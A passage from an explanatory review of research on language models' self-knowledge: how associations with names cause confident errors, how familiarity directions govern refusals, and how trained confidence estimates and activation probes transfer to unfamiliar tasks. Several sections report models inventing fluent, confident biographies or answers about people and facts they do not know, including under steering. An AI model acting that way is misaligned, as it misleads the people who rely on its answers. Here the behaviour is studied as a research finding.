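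To identify such errors, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as based on an association with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 wrong answers based on associations and 7,381 other wrong answers.

Inside the model, wrong answers based on associations closely resembled correct ones. Methods for detecting false answers separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Some of this similarity comes from the labelling, because the researchers selected these errors for their dependence on the name. But these errors and correct answers also responded in much the same way when the researchers disrupted activations at the name or at the end of the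 prompt, a test that played no part in the labelling.

These errors were more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were wrong and based on an association, compared with 1% among the least viewed. Another 34% of answers about the most viewed subjects were wrong but did not depend strongly on the name, so misleading associations accounted for only about three in ten of the errors on those subjects.

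A model's activations may contain more specific information than whether it recognises a name. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions in the activations that predict whether a model will recall an individual fact correctly. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that distinguished right from wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUROC of 0.73. How useful this feature is on unfamiliar kinds of question depends on how well such signals generalise, as it does for probes that predict success.

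Recognising a name also doesn't show whether a model can carry out a procedure. A model may recognise every word of the altered river-crossing puzzle and still apply the wrong solution. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts. Results are mixed on a broader property, whether a question can be answered at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found features for this property in Gemma 2 that work across several kinds of question, but the standard search method failed to pick them out. The study found no such features in the Llama 3 autoencoders it tested.

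### Models that recognise a name and answer anyway

A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still rarely or never decline to answer. In Brzezinka's experiment, the four Polish models refused in only 2 of 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split between models, some of which often declined to describe little-known people while others always wrote a confident biography.

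In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested the link between recognition and refusal in Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction by subtracting the model's average activations on obscure or invented athletes from its average activations on famous ones. Pushing the activations towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards familiarity lowered refusals about obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Random pushes of the same size produced no refusals and often made the text incoherent. The effect was stronger than that of the "known" feature in Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, although Brzezinka used a different kind of direction and applied it throughout the answer.

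Gemma-4-12B's refusals also depended on the type of subject. It declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% of the time when asked about cities, which suggests that it had learned to be cautious about biographies in particular. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models tested never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their activations also separated real names from invented ones.

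Smaller models may not decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before its training cutoff and 488 about later events. The model refused 147 times, always on questions about later events, nearly all of which named a year. It refused none of the questions about obscure older facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. The date therefore seems to have triggered the refusals, rather than a general signal that the model lacked the answer.

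Kazei found no distinct feature for wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B and suggests that they occur because the model tries to answer by default when it lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues describe the opposite default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both accounts could be right, since the two models were trained differently.

Steering can also make refusals look easier to produce than they are. Kazei could make Qwen3-1.7B begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of these replies ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact, so steering changed how the model began its reply without changing what it knew.

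### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Whether a model declines or guesses probably depends in part on finetuning, the later training on example prompts and responses. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a finetuned model gets an unfamiliar question wrong, its answer tends to resemble the responses in finetuning examples about concepts the base model never learned. The model learns to make up specific facts if those responses supply specific facts, but it can learn to say "I don't know" if developers change the responses to that.

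Developers have since described similar training. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2's technical report also says that examples encouraging refusals improved the model's factual accuracy.

Such training works less well when the subject is familiar. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions they had got wrong and still answer those they had got right. The model learned to decline 82% of the questions it had got wrong when the errors didn't depend on an association with the name, but only 33% when they did. Its activations on the second group were too similar to those on questions it could answer. A finetuned model could therefore be cautious about Michael Batkin but still name the wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy.

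## Does confidence trained on one kind of question carry over to another?

Developers can train a model to estimate its chance of success by grading its answers to many questions, then training it to predict the grades. The estimates usually become good on questions like those in the training set. On other tasks, they still tend to separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't, though less well. Calibration carries over poorly, so the estimates can be too high or too low.

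### Predicting success from the question alone

Much of this work goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters to estimate, from the question alone, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

To create the training data, the researchers had each model answer every question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question entered the training set 30 times, with 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a classifier to the model and finetuned the whole model along with it. If the classifier's estimate for this question is $p$, the training loss is

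$$-20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, so $p = 2/3$. The classifier therefore learns how often the model answers a question correctly, not just whether it can ever do so.

A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. Picking numbers at random would succeed about three-quarters of the time. An estimate of 0.75 would therefore be a good forecast of success, though it would be odd to describe it as the probability that the model knows the answer.

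### From trivia to stories, sums and code

One version of the classifier was trained only on TriviaQA. Another was also trained on arithmetic problems, short Python functions and LAMBADA, a test in which the model fills in the missing last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The table gives the results for the largest model. AUROC here measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model answers correctly in more than half of its attempts from the rest.

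| | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the classifier had an above-chance AUROC on every other task. Its P(IK) estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other tasks. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, including those the model could complete, and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always estimating 50%.

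Discrimination can carry over without calibration, as the arithmetic results show. The classifier trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Training on arithmetic raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score by more than three-quarters, so most of the original error was probably in the level of the confidence estimates rather than their order.

On GSM8K, the direction of the error changed. The classifier trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. The broader training still raised the AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, so it made P(IK) more useful for choosing between problems. (Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier scores on GSM8K are misleading, because they mainly reflect the many problems the model failed.)

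These results contradict the simplest version of the claim. The same model was underconfident on a novel task after one kind of training and overconfident on the same task after another. But the tasks were novel only to the classifier. About 10% of the model's pretraining data was code, for example, so Python was hardly new to the model.

Larger models generalised better. Among models trained on trivia alone, the larger ones generally had higher AUROC on arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA, and they tended to be better calibrated too. Kadavath and colleagues tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were too hard for the others.

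### The model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

Two of the experiments suggest that P(IK) reflects more than which questions are hard for any model, though a classifier could do well by learning only that. In the first, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the classifier had trained only on questions without articles. Across TriviaQA, short articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

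Hints had a similar effect on the school mathematics problems. The more of a correct solution the prompt included, the higher the model's P(IK) generally rose. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less, and hints copied from a different problem lowered it. A classifier that only recognised hard topics wouldn't respond this way, because the problem's topic stayed the same.

The second experiment compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data. Each learned to predict its own probability of success on trivia questions, called P(IK). On the 650 test questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but only by about 6 percentage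 points. Most of what P(IK) captured on these questions was common to both models, such as how hard the question looks.

### When the new questions are easier

Whether confidence is too high or too low on a new task can depend on how hard the training questions were. For example, a model that always stated its average success rate from training as its confidence would be overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones.

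Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer, and compared these estimates with this kind of constant forecast. The training questions involved addition and subtraction, and the target for each was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type. An easy question could therefore get a low target if GPT-3 usually failed others of its type.

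One test set contained questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 was much more accurate on these, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, compared with 21% on the training questions. The other test set, on multiplication and division, was somewhat harder than the training questions. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, calculated like ECE but with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

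| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 31 points | 9 points |
| Finetuned GPT-3 | 16 points | 19 points |

On the easier set, finetuned GPT-3 raised its confidence enough that its error was half the constant forecast's, but it was still underconfident. On the harder set, its calibration error was twice the constant forecast's, although their Brier scores were almost equal (0.155 and 0.153).

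When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplication and division instead, its error on the easier set was 41 points, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 40. GPT-3 had done so badly on these training questions that targets above 50% were very rare. The researchers suspect that the finetuned model stated only percentages it had seen in training, which would have left it few high percentages to choose from.

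The same effect could explain why P(IK) became too high on GSM8K after broader training, if the model solved the added tasks more often than GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Kadavath and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### New subjects, new formats and other models' answers

More varied training data may help confidence carry over. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) finetuned six LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 public question sets. The models learned to estimate whether a given answer was correct, so the confidence is again judged after the answer is produced.

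The training data included almost no social science, yet the confidence estimates were about as good there as in other subjects. Estimates trained on multiple-choice questions also worked on open-ended ones, although transfer in the opposite direction was easier. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions required finetuning the model itself, because a probe on the frozen model didn't transfer well. The finetuned models also gave lower confidence to questions without a known answer than untrained methods did.

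Results on programming tasks, which were further from the training data, depended on the model:

| | Tasks solved | AUROC before training | AUROC after | ECE before training | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

Both models became much better at telling right programs from wrong ones. Mistral-7B also became better calibrated, but LLaMA-2-7B's calibration got slightly worse. Nearly all of LLaMA-2-7B's 46.4-point calibration error must be overconfidence, because a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy, which limits underconfidence to 3.2 points of the error. The other 43.2 points or more are overconfidence, offset in the average by at most 3.2 points of underconfidence, so the model's mean confidence is at least 40 points above its accuracy.

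Kapoor and colleagues illustrate two ways to learn such estimates with the example of a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone with a spreadsheet of her error rates could recognise which language she is speaking and look up how often she makes mistakes in it, without understanding what she says. Someone who had learned the language could instead check what she said for mistakes.

To separate judging the question from checking the answer, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades. A model trained on this data could learn which questions are often answered incorrectly, but not what makes an answer right. It did surprisingly well, performing about as well as a probe on a frozen model but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The confidence estimates therefore relied partly on the question and partly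 on checking the answer.

Neither method requires a model to judge itself. Mistral-7B was better at judging LLaMA-2-7B's answers than LLaMA-2-7B was. Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own P(IK), but the two results are compatible because Mistral-7B was given the answer and could check it.

### Ten models and five sets of questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what information models use when trained to estimate their confidence, both on questions similar to those used in training and on very different ones. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. All questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without writing out any working.

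The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, MedMCQA, which covers medicine, and a new set of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had one version with four options and one with ten, which made five sets in all. The researchers split each set by topic, so no topic appeared in both training and testing:

- **MMLU-Pro:** the models trained on 11 subjects, such as law and biology, and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy.
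- **MedMCQA:** the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and the other 18 categories were for training.
- **Arithmetic:** the test consisted of multiplication by a one-digit number. Training covered harder multiplication, as well as addition and subtraction at all levels.

The researchers chose these splits so that the models would be about equally accurate on training and test questions. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points on every set.

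Yax and colleagues obtained trained confidence by adding a linear probe to the end of each network, along with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the network processes a question. They trained both to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The modified network could no longer answer questions, so they used it only for these predictions.

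Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions ($r = 0.04$). After training, the correlation was 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that part of this difference may come from replacing a stated percentage with a probe. Correlation doesn't measure calibration, since it would stay the same if every estimate were 20 points too high.

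### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues then compared trained confidence with two properties of the original model's answers. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives to option $j$ out of $M$ options. Its accuracy on the question is the probability it gives to the correct option:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_{\text{correct}}$$

Output consistency ignores which option is correct:

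$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answers. When all $M$ options are equally likely, $H$ is $\ln M$ and consistency is 0. When one option has all the probability, $H$ is 0 and consistency is 1.

Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 95% to one wrong option and 5% to the correct one. Its accuracy is 0.05. The entropy is

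$$H = -0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.199$$

Consistency is therefore $1 - 0.199/1.386 \approx 0.86$. The table compares this case with three others.

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the correct option, 5% on a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 95% on a wrong option, 5% on the correct one | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 50% on the correct option, 50% on a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

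If confidence equals consistency, it is 0.86 in both of the first two cases. That is 9 percentage points too low when the model's preferred option is right and 81 percentage points too high when it is wrong.

After Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions from MedMCQA, its confidence on held-out topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was about right on questions where the model strongly preferred the correct option, but far too high on many where it strongly preferred a wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. Predicting a success rate below chance would have required detecting that the model's preferred answer was probably wrong.

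On four-option arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it could be used to detect even the errors that the model made consistently.

### Near and far from the training questions

To summarise such comparisons, Yax and colleagues subtract one correlation from the other:

$$\Delta r = r(\text{confidence}, \text{accuracy}) - r(\text{confidence}, \text{consistency})$$

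A positive $\Delta r$ means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative value means the reverse. On the held-out topics of each set, $\Delta r$ averaged 0.27 for arithmetic and −0.12 for MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA.

The researchers suspected that this difference arose because one-digit multiplication closely resembles the other arithmetic problems, whereas philosophy has less in common with law or biology. They therefore tested every trained forecaster on all five sets.

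| Trained on | Tested on | Average $\Delta r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

Forecasters trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on the arithmetic problems too, so arithmetic isn't simply a subject in which accuracy is easy to predict. Because the test questions and the original models were the same, difficulty can't explain the change. Most studies of novel tasks lack this control, although here the questions were new only to the forecaster.

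Confidence can still be a good guide to accuracy when $\Delta r$ is −0.13. In the medical example, which had that same value, confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. Consistency is a good substitute for accuracy when a model is usually right about the answers it strongly prefers.

Yax and colleagues also measured distance for individual questions. An embedding model turned each question and its options into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. A test question's distance from a training set is its average distance to the 100 nearest training questions:

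$$d = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl(1 - \cos\theta_i\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between the test question and its $i$-th nearest training question. For each question, the researchers then compared two errors:

$$\Delta e = |\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}| - |\text{consistency} - \text{confidence}|$$

This measure is negative when confidence is closer to accuracy and positive when it is closer to consistency. It rose with distance (correlation 0.49) across 38,581 test questions and the five training sets.

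That correlation is moderate, since distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in $\Delta e$. 24,000 of the test questions are one-digit multiplications, and each problem appears in both four-option and ten-option versions, so a difference between arithmetic and everything else could produce much of the trend. The comparison between training sets is stronger evidence that distance matters, because it uses the same test questions each time.

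### What the forecaster learns first

Early in training, confidence began to follow consistency on every set of questions. On the academic and medical sets, it later followed accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but it kept following consistency for the held-out topics. The forecaster had apparently memorised how well the model did on particular questions, which didn't help with new subjects.

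A probe at the end of a network might read consistency easily, because the network is about to turn the same activations into answer probabilities. Yax and colleagues tested this by training new forecasters with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy on held-out topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions, with a $\Delta r$ of −0.13, but on arithmetic the advantage of accuracy nearly disappeared, at 0.02. The probe therefore doesn't need the final answer probabilities to estimate consistency, but predicting accuracy seems to need something from the later layers. With the probe in the middle, distance also hardly predicted whether confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency ($r = 0.07$).

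### Two kinds of self-knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe confidence that tracks the consistency of a model's answers as a first-person form of self-knowledge. It depends on a property of the model's own state, how concentrated its answers are, so it is available for any question. They compare confidence that tracks accuracy to a third-person form, in which the model learns its record on certain topics just as an outside observer could. That record doesn't cover topics that are new to the model.

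A simple calculation shows how the two could work together. Suppose a model puts 95% on its preferred option and 5% on one other on every question in a subject. Its preferred option is right on a share $k$ of the questions, and otherwise the correct option gets the 5%. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95k + 0.05(1-k) = 0.05 + 0.9k$$

Consistency is 0.86 on every question. In a familiar subject where $k = 0.9$, average accuracy is also 0.86, so a confidence equal to consistency is perfectly calibrated. In a new subject where $k = 0.5$, average accuracy is 0.50, so the same confidence is 36 percentage points too high. To correct this, the forecaster would need the value of $k$ for the new subject, which it lacks.

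This could explain how the claim about novel tasks might be true. If a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers, it will be too high on new subjects where the model is often wrong but as consistent as on familiar ones. If the answers become less consistent as accuracy falls, confidence will fall too, and the model may show little or no overconfidence. Yax and colleagues don't report mean confidence minus accuracy, so we can't tell from their results which case is more common.

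The third-person part of the account is less certain. The arithmetic test questions were all on one topic, one-digit multiplication, so a forecaster that knew only the model's average record on that topic would give every question the same estimate, and the correlation would be zero. A correlation of 0.99 requires much more detailed knowledge of how the questions differ. The forecaster may have learned which digits or number lengths cause errors, as an observer could. But it also trained on 108,000 arithmetic problems, so it may have learned to work out the correct option and predicted errors by checking the original model's answers.

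Building the forecaster on a different model would help to test this account. If tracking accuracy relies on third-person knowledge, the new forecaster should learn the original model's record about as well. But it should be worse at predicting the original model's consistency on distant subjects, because it has no access to that model's internal state. Yax and colleagues didn't run this test.

They also argue that a model may have no internal way to detect some of its errors, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. People may have a similar limit. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected more how consistently they would give the same answer than whether it was right. The two studies define consistency differently, so the parallel is loose.

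### Tasks with more than one right answer

Consistency might not be the signal that transfers to every kind of task. The P(IK) classifier trained on trivia gave low estimates for almost all LAMBADA passages. If its estimates had depended on consistency, they should have been high wherever the model reliably produced the same word. The two studies used different models, training data and forms of question, so it is hard to say why P(IK) behaved differently.

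Consistency can also be a poor guide to success when a task has many solutions. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by sampling 200 answers to each question and using their entropy to predict whether the model could answer it. On trivia, low entropy indicated that the model knew the answer. On a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse predictor as models grew, because the larger models solved harder problems and often wrote many different correct programs. A forecaster that relied on consistency would rate such a model as unsure of problems it can solve in several ways. Yax and colleagues used only questions with one correct option, so their experiments don't show what trained confidence would track on an unfamiliar programming task.

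## Can success on an unfamiliar task be read from a model's internal state?

A model's activations may contain better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence does. If so, researchers could train a probe to extract that information. This would help with unfamiliar tasks only if a probe trained on one kind of task also worked on others. So far, probes have transferred well between kinds of factual question, less consistently between sets of mathematics problems, and unreliably to tasks that differ more from those they were trained on.

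### A direction from wrong answers to right ones

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a very simple probe. They gave six open models TriviaQA questions and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

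$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{right}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{wrong}}$$

A new question with activations $\mathbf{h}$ gets a score that depends on how far it lies along this direction from the midpoint $\mathbf{m}$ between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{m})^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 2) before right answers and (1, 2) before wrong ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 2). A question at (2.5, 5) scores 0.5, its distance past the midpoint along that direction, which puts it on the side of the right answers. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

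Training the probe on a few thousand questions worked as well as training it on the full set of 48,540, and 160 questions were enough for a usable probe.

The researchers compared the probe with the model's verbalised confidence before answering and with an assessor, a classifier that predicts the model's success from the text of the question alone. They trained the probe and the assessor only on trivia, then tested them on other questions. The table gives the average AUROC across the six models.

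| | Stated confidence | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The assessor did slightly better on trivia but lost more on the other factual questions. This suggests that the activations contain information about the model's own chances that the text of the question doesn't. On the three other factual sets, the probe's advantage over the better alternative ranged from −4 to 22 AUROC points, depending on the model and the set. (The paper's text gives 4 to 22, which leaves out the one case where the probe did worse.)

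The probe beat stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons, so the models' activations usually contained more information about success than the percentages they stated. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it learned from thousands of graded answers and the models had no training in stating their confidence. One of the exceptions was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and the probe 0.84.

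The probe may partly detect famous names, as the "known" features in Gemma 2 do. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. The question about A. A. Milne was among the highest-scoring ones answered wrong, with a birth year ten years too late. Questions scored very low when a model replied that it didn't know, although the prompt asked for an answer.

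### The ranking carries over, but the threshold doesn't

The probe's score is not a probability, so it can't be overconfident or underconfident. But a user who wants to predict success from it must choose a threshold, and the right threshold can change from one task to another.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested this. For Qwen 2.5 7B on city questions, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was only 51.5% with a threshold chosen on trivia. A probe and threshold based on city questions reached 76.2%. For Ministral 8B, accuracy was 50.0% with the trivia probe and threshold and 77.4% with those based on city questions. These percentages appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rule that predicted success for every question, or failure for every question, would score 50%.

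A better threshold would probably have fixed most of the problem for Qwen. If the scores before right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a well-chosen threshold would classify about 76% of cases correctly at an AUROC of 0.84. P(IK) trained on trivia showed the same split on arithmetic problems. An internal signal may therefore help a user choose which of two unfamiliar tasks to give a model, even if it doesn't show whether the model can do either.

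### Why word problems are different

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe trained on trivia questions predicted success on simple arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86, but failed to predict success on word problems that take several steps. The arithmetic results complicate their conclusion that the signal for factual questions doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning.

The test was also unusual because the prompt asked for only the final number, so the models had to solve each problem without writing out any working. They got 11% to 44% right. Success under these conditions may have little to do with whether a model could solve the problem when allowed to write out its working, as it normally would.

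Some of the failure came from the choice of layer. The researchers chose the layer that worked best on trivia, which in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. When they instead chose layer 32, the best layer for GSM8K, the trivia probe's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63. In the other five models, choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised it by 1 to 9 points. Some of this gain could be luck, since the highest of many results is often high partly by chance.

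The activations contained some information about success on these problems. Probes trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, while the trivia probes stayed at about 50%.

### Hard for people or hard for the model

A probe could predict success by detecting how hard a problem is for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), using a dataset of difficulty scores based on students' results. They trained linear probes on the model's activations before it started its answer. One set predicted the difficulty scores, and another predicted the model's own success rate.

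The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and true values. GPT-OSS-20B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort.

| | Human difficulty | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

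The activations are therefore a better predictor of how hard a problem is for students than of how often the model itself will solve it. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B only five times per problem. Its measured success rate could take just six values, and at high effort many problems must have tied at the top. But they ran the Qwen models 50 times per problem, and the gap was still more than 20 points.

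At every level of reasoning effort, the probe's predictions of GPT-OSS-20B's success identified the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. As effort increased, the rank correlation between the predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

GPT-OSS-20B produced longer working on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so long working doesn't necessarily mean the model is likely to fail. If its stated confidence also depended on how hard people find a problem, it would be too cautious about problems that are hard only for people, but Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't ask the model to state its confidence.

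### More effort, less predictable success?

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that probes became less reliable as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The model's accuracy rose from 86.6% at low effort to 92.0% at high effort, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The accuracy figures are for MATH, a set of competition problems, but the AUROC figures are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder contest. Taken separately, the three datasets show a less general decline. Success here means that the most common of the model's five answers is correct.

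| | Accuracy, low effort | Accuracy, high effort | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% | 92.0% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% | 94.4% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AMC | 60.3% | 83.7% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 0.73 | 0.38 |

On MATH, the AUROC hardly changed. The largest fall was on AIME 2025, where the model failed only two problems at high effort. Each of those problems determines half of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the probe's ranking to the bottom would change it by 0.50. Without AIME 2025, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

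The AMC result is better evidence of a decline because it covers 2,975 problems, of which the model still failed nearly 500 at high effort. The decline may occur because longer reasoning solves the problems that are recognisably hard, leaving failures that depend more on mistakes nobody could foresee from the question.

The researchers also tried a small neural network as a probe, which can detect patterns that a single direction misses. At high effort, its average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe, which they took as evidence that the signal was still present in a more complex form. But the whole advantage comes from the two failed AIME problems. The network did worse than the linear probe by 3 points on MATH and 7 points on GSM8K.

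On familiar kinds of problem, even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among five models or effort settings for each MATH problem, and matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 30% of the cost.

### Problems written later

Two of the tests used newer problems. One was AIME 2025, which was new to the AIME probes because they had trained only on contests from 1983 to 2024. The most informative setting was GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, because it solved 12 of the 30 problems and failed 18. The AUROC of 0.73 suggests that the probe still worked, but with so few problems the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.54 to 0.92.

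For programming, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems labeled by date, and split it by each model's release date to limit contamination. The probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed.

| | Problems solved | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, words of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
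| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The probes still worked on problems with a later date. But a classifier based only on which words each problem contained did nearly as well, and for the DeepSeek model slightly better. The probes may therefore have largely detected the type of problem, such as a short exercise or a long contest task. They were also trained on other problems from the same collection, so their training had covered this kind of task. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

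### From one kind of reasoning to another

They did test transfer between sets of mathematics problems. In three Qwen models without reasoning training, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 5 to 8 AUROC points lower on MATH than a probe trained on MATH. The gap was 15 to 31 points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K was usually better, perhaps because MATH covers a wider range of problems.

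*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between mathematics and logic. The researchers split reasoning models' working into sections that each ended in a possible answer, and trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct. This is easier than predicting success from the question alone, because the model has already reached an intermediate answer. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with AUROC first and ECE second.

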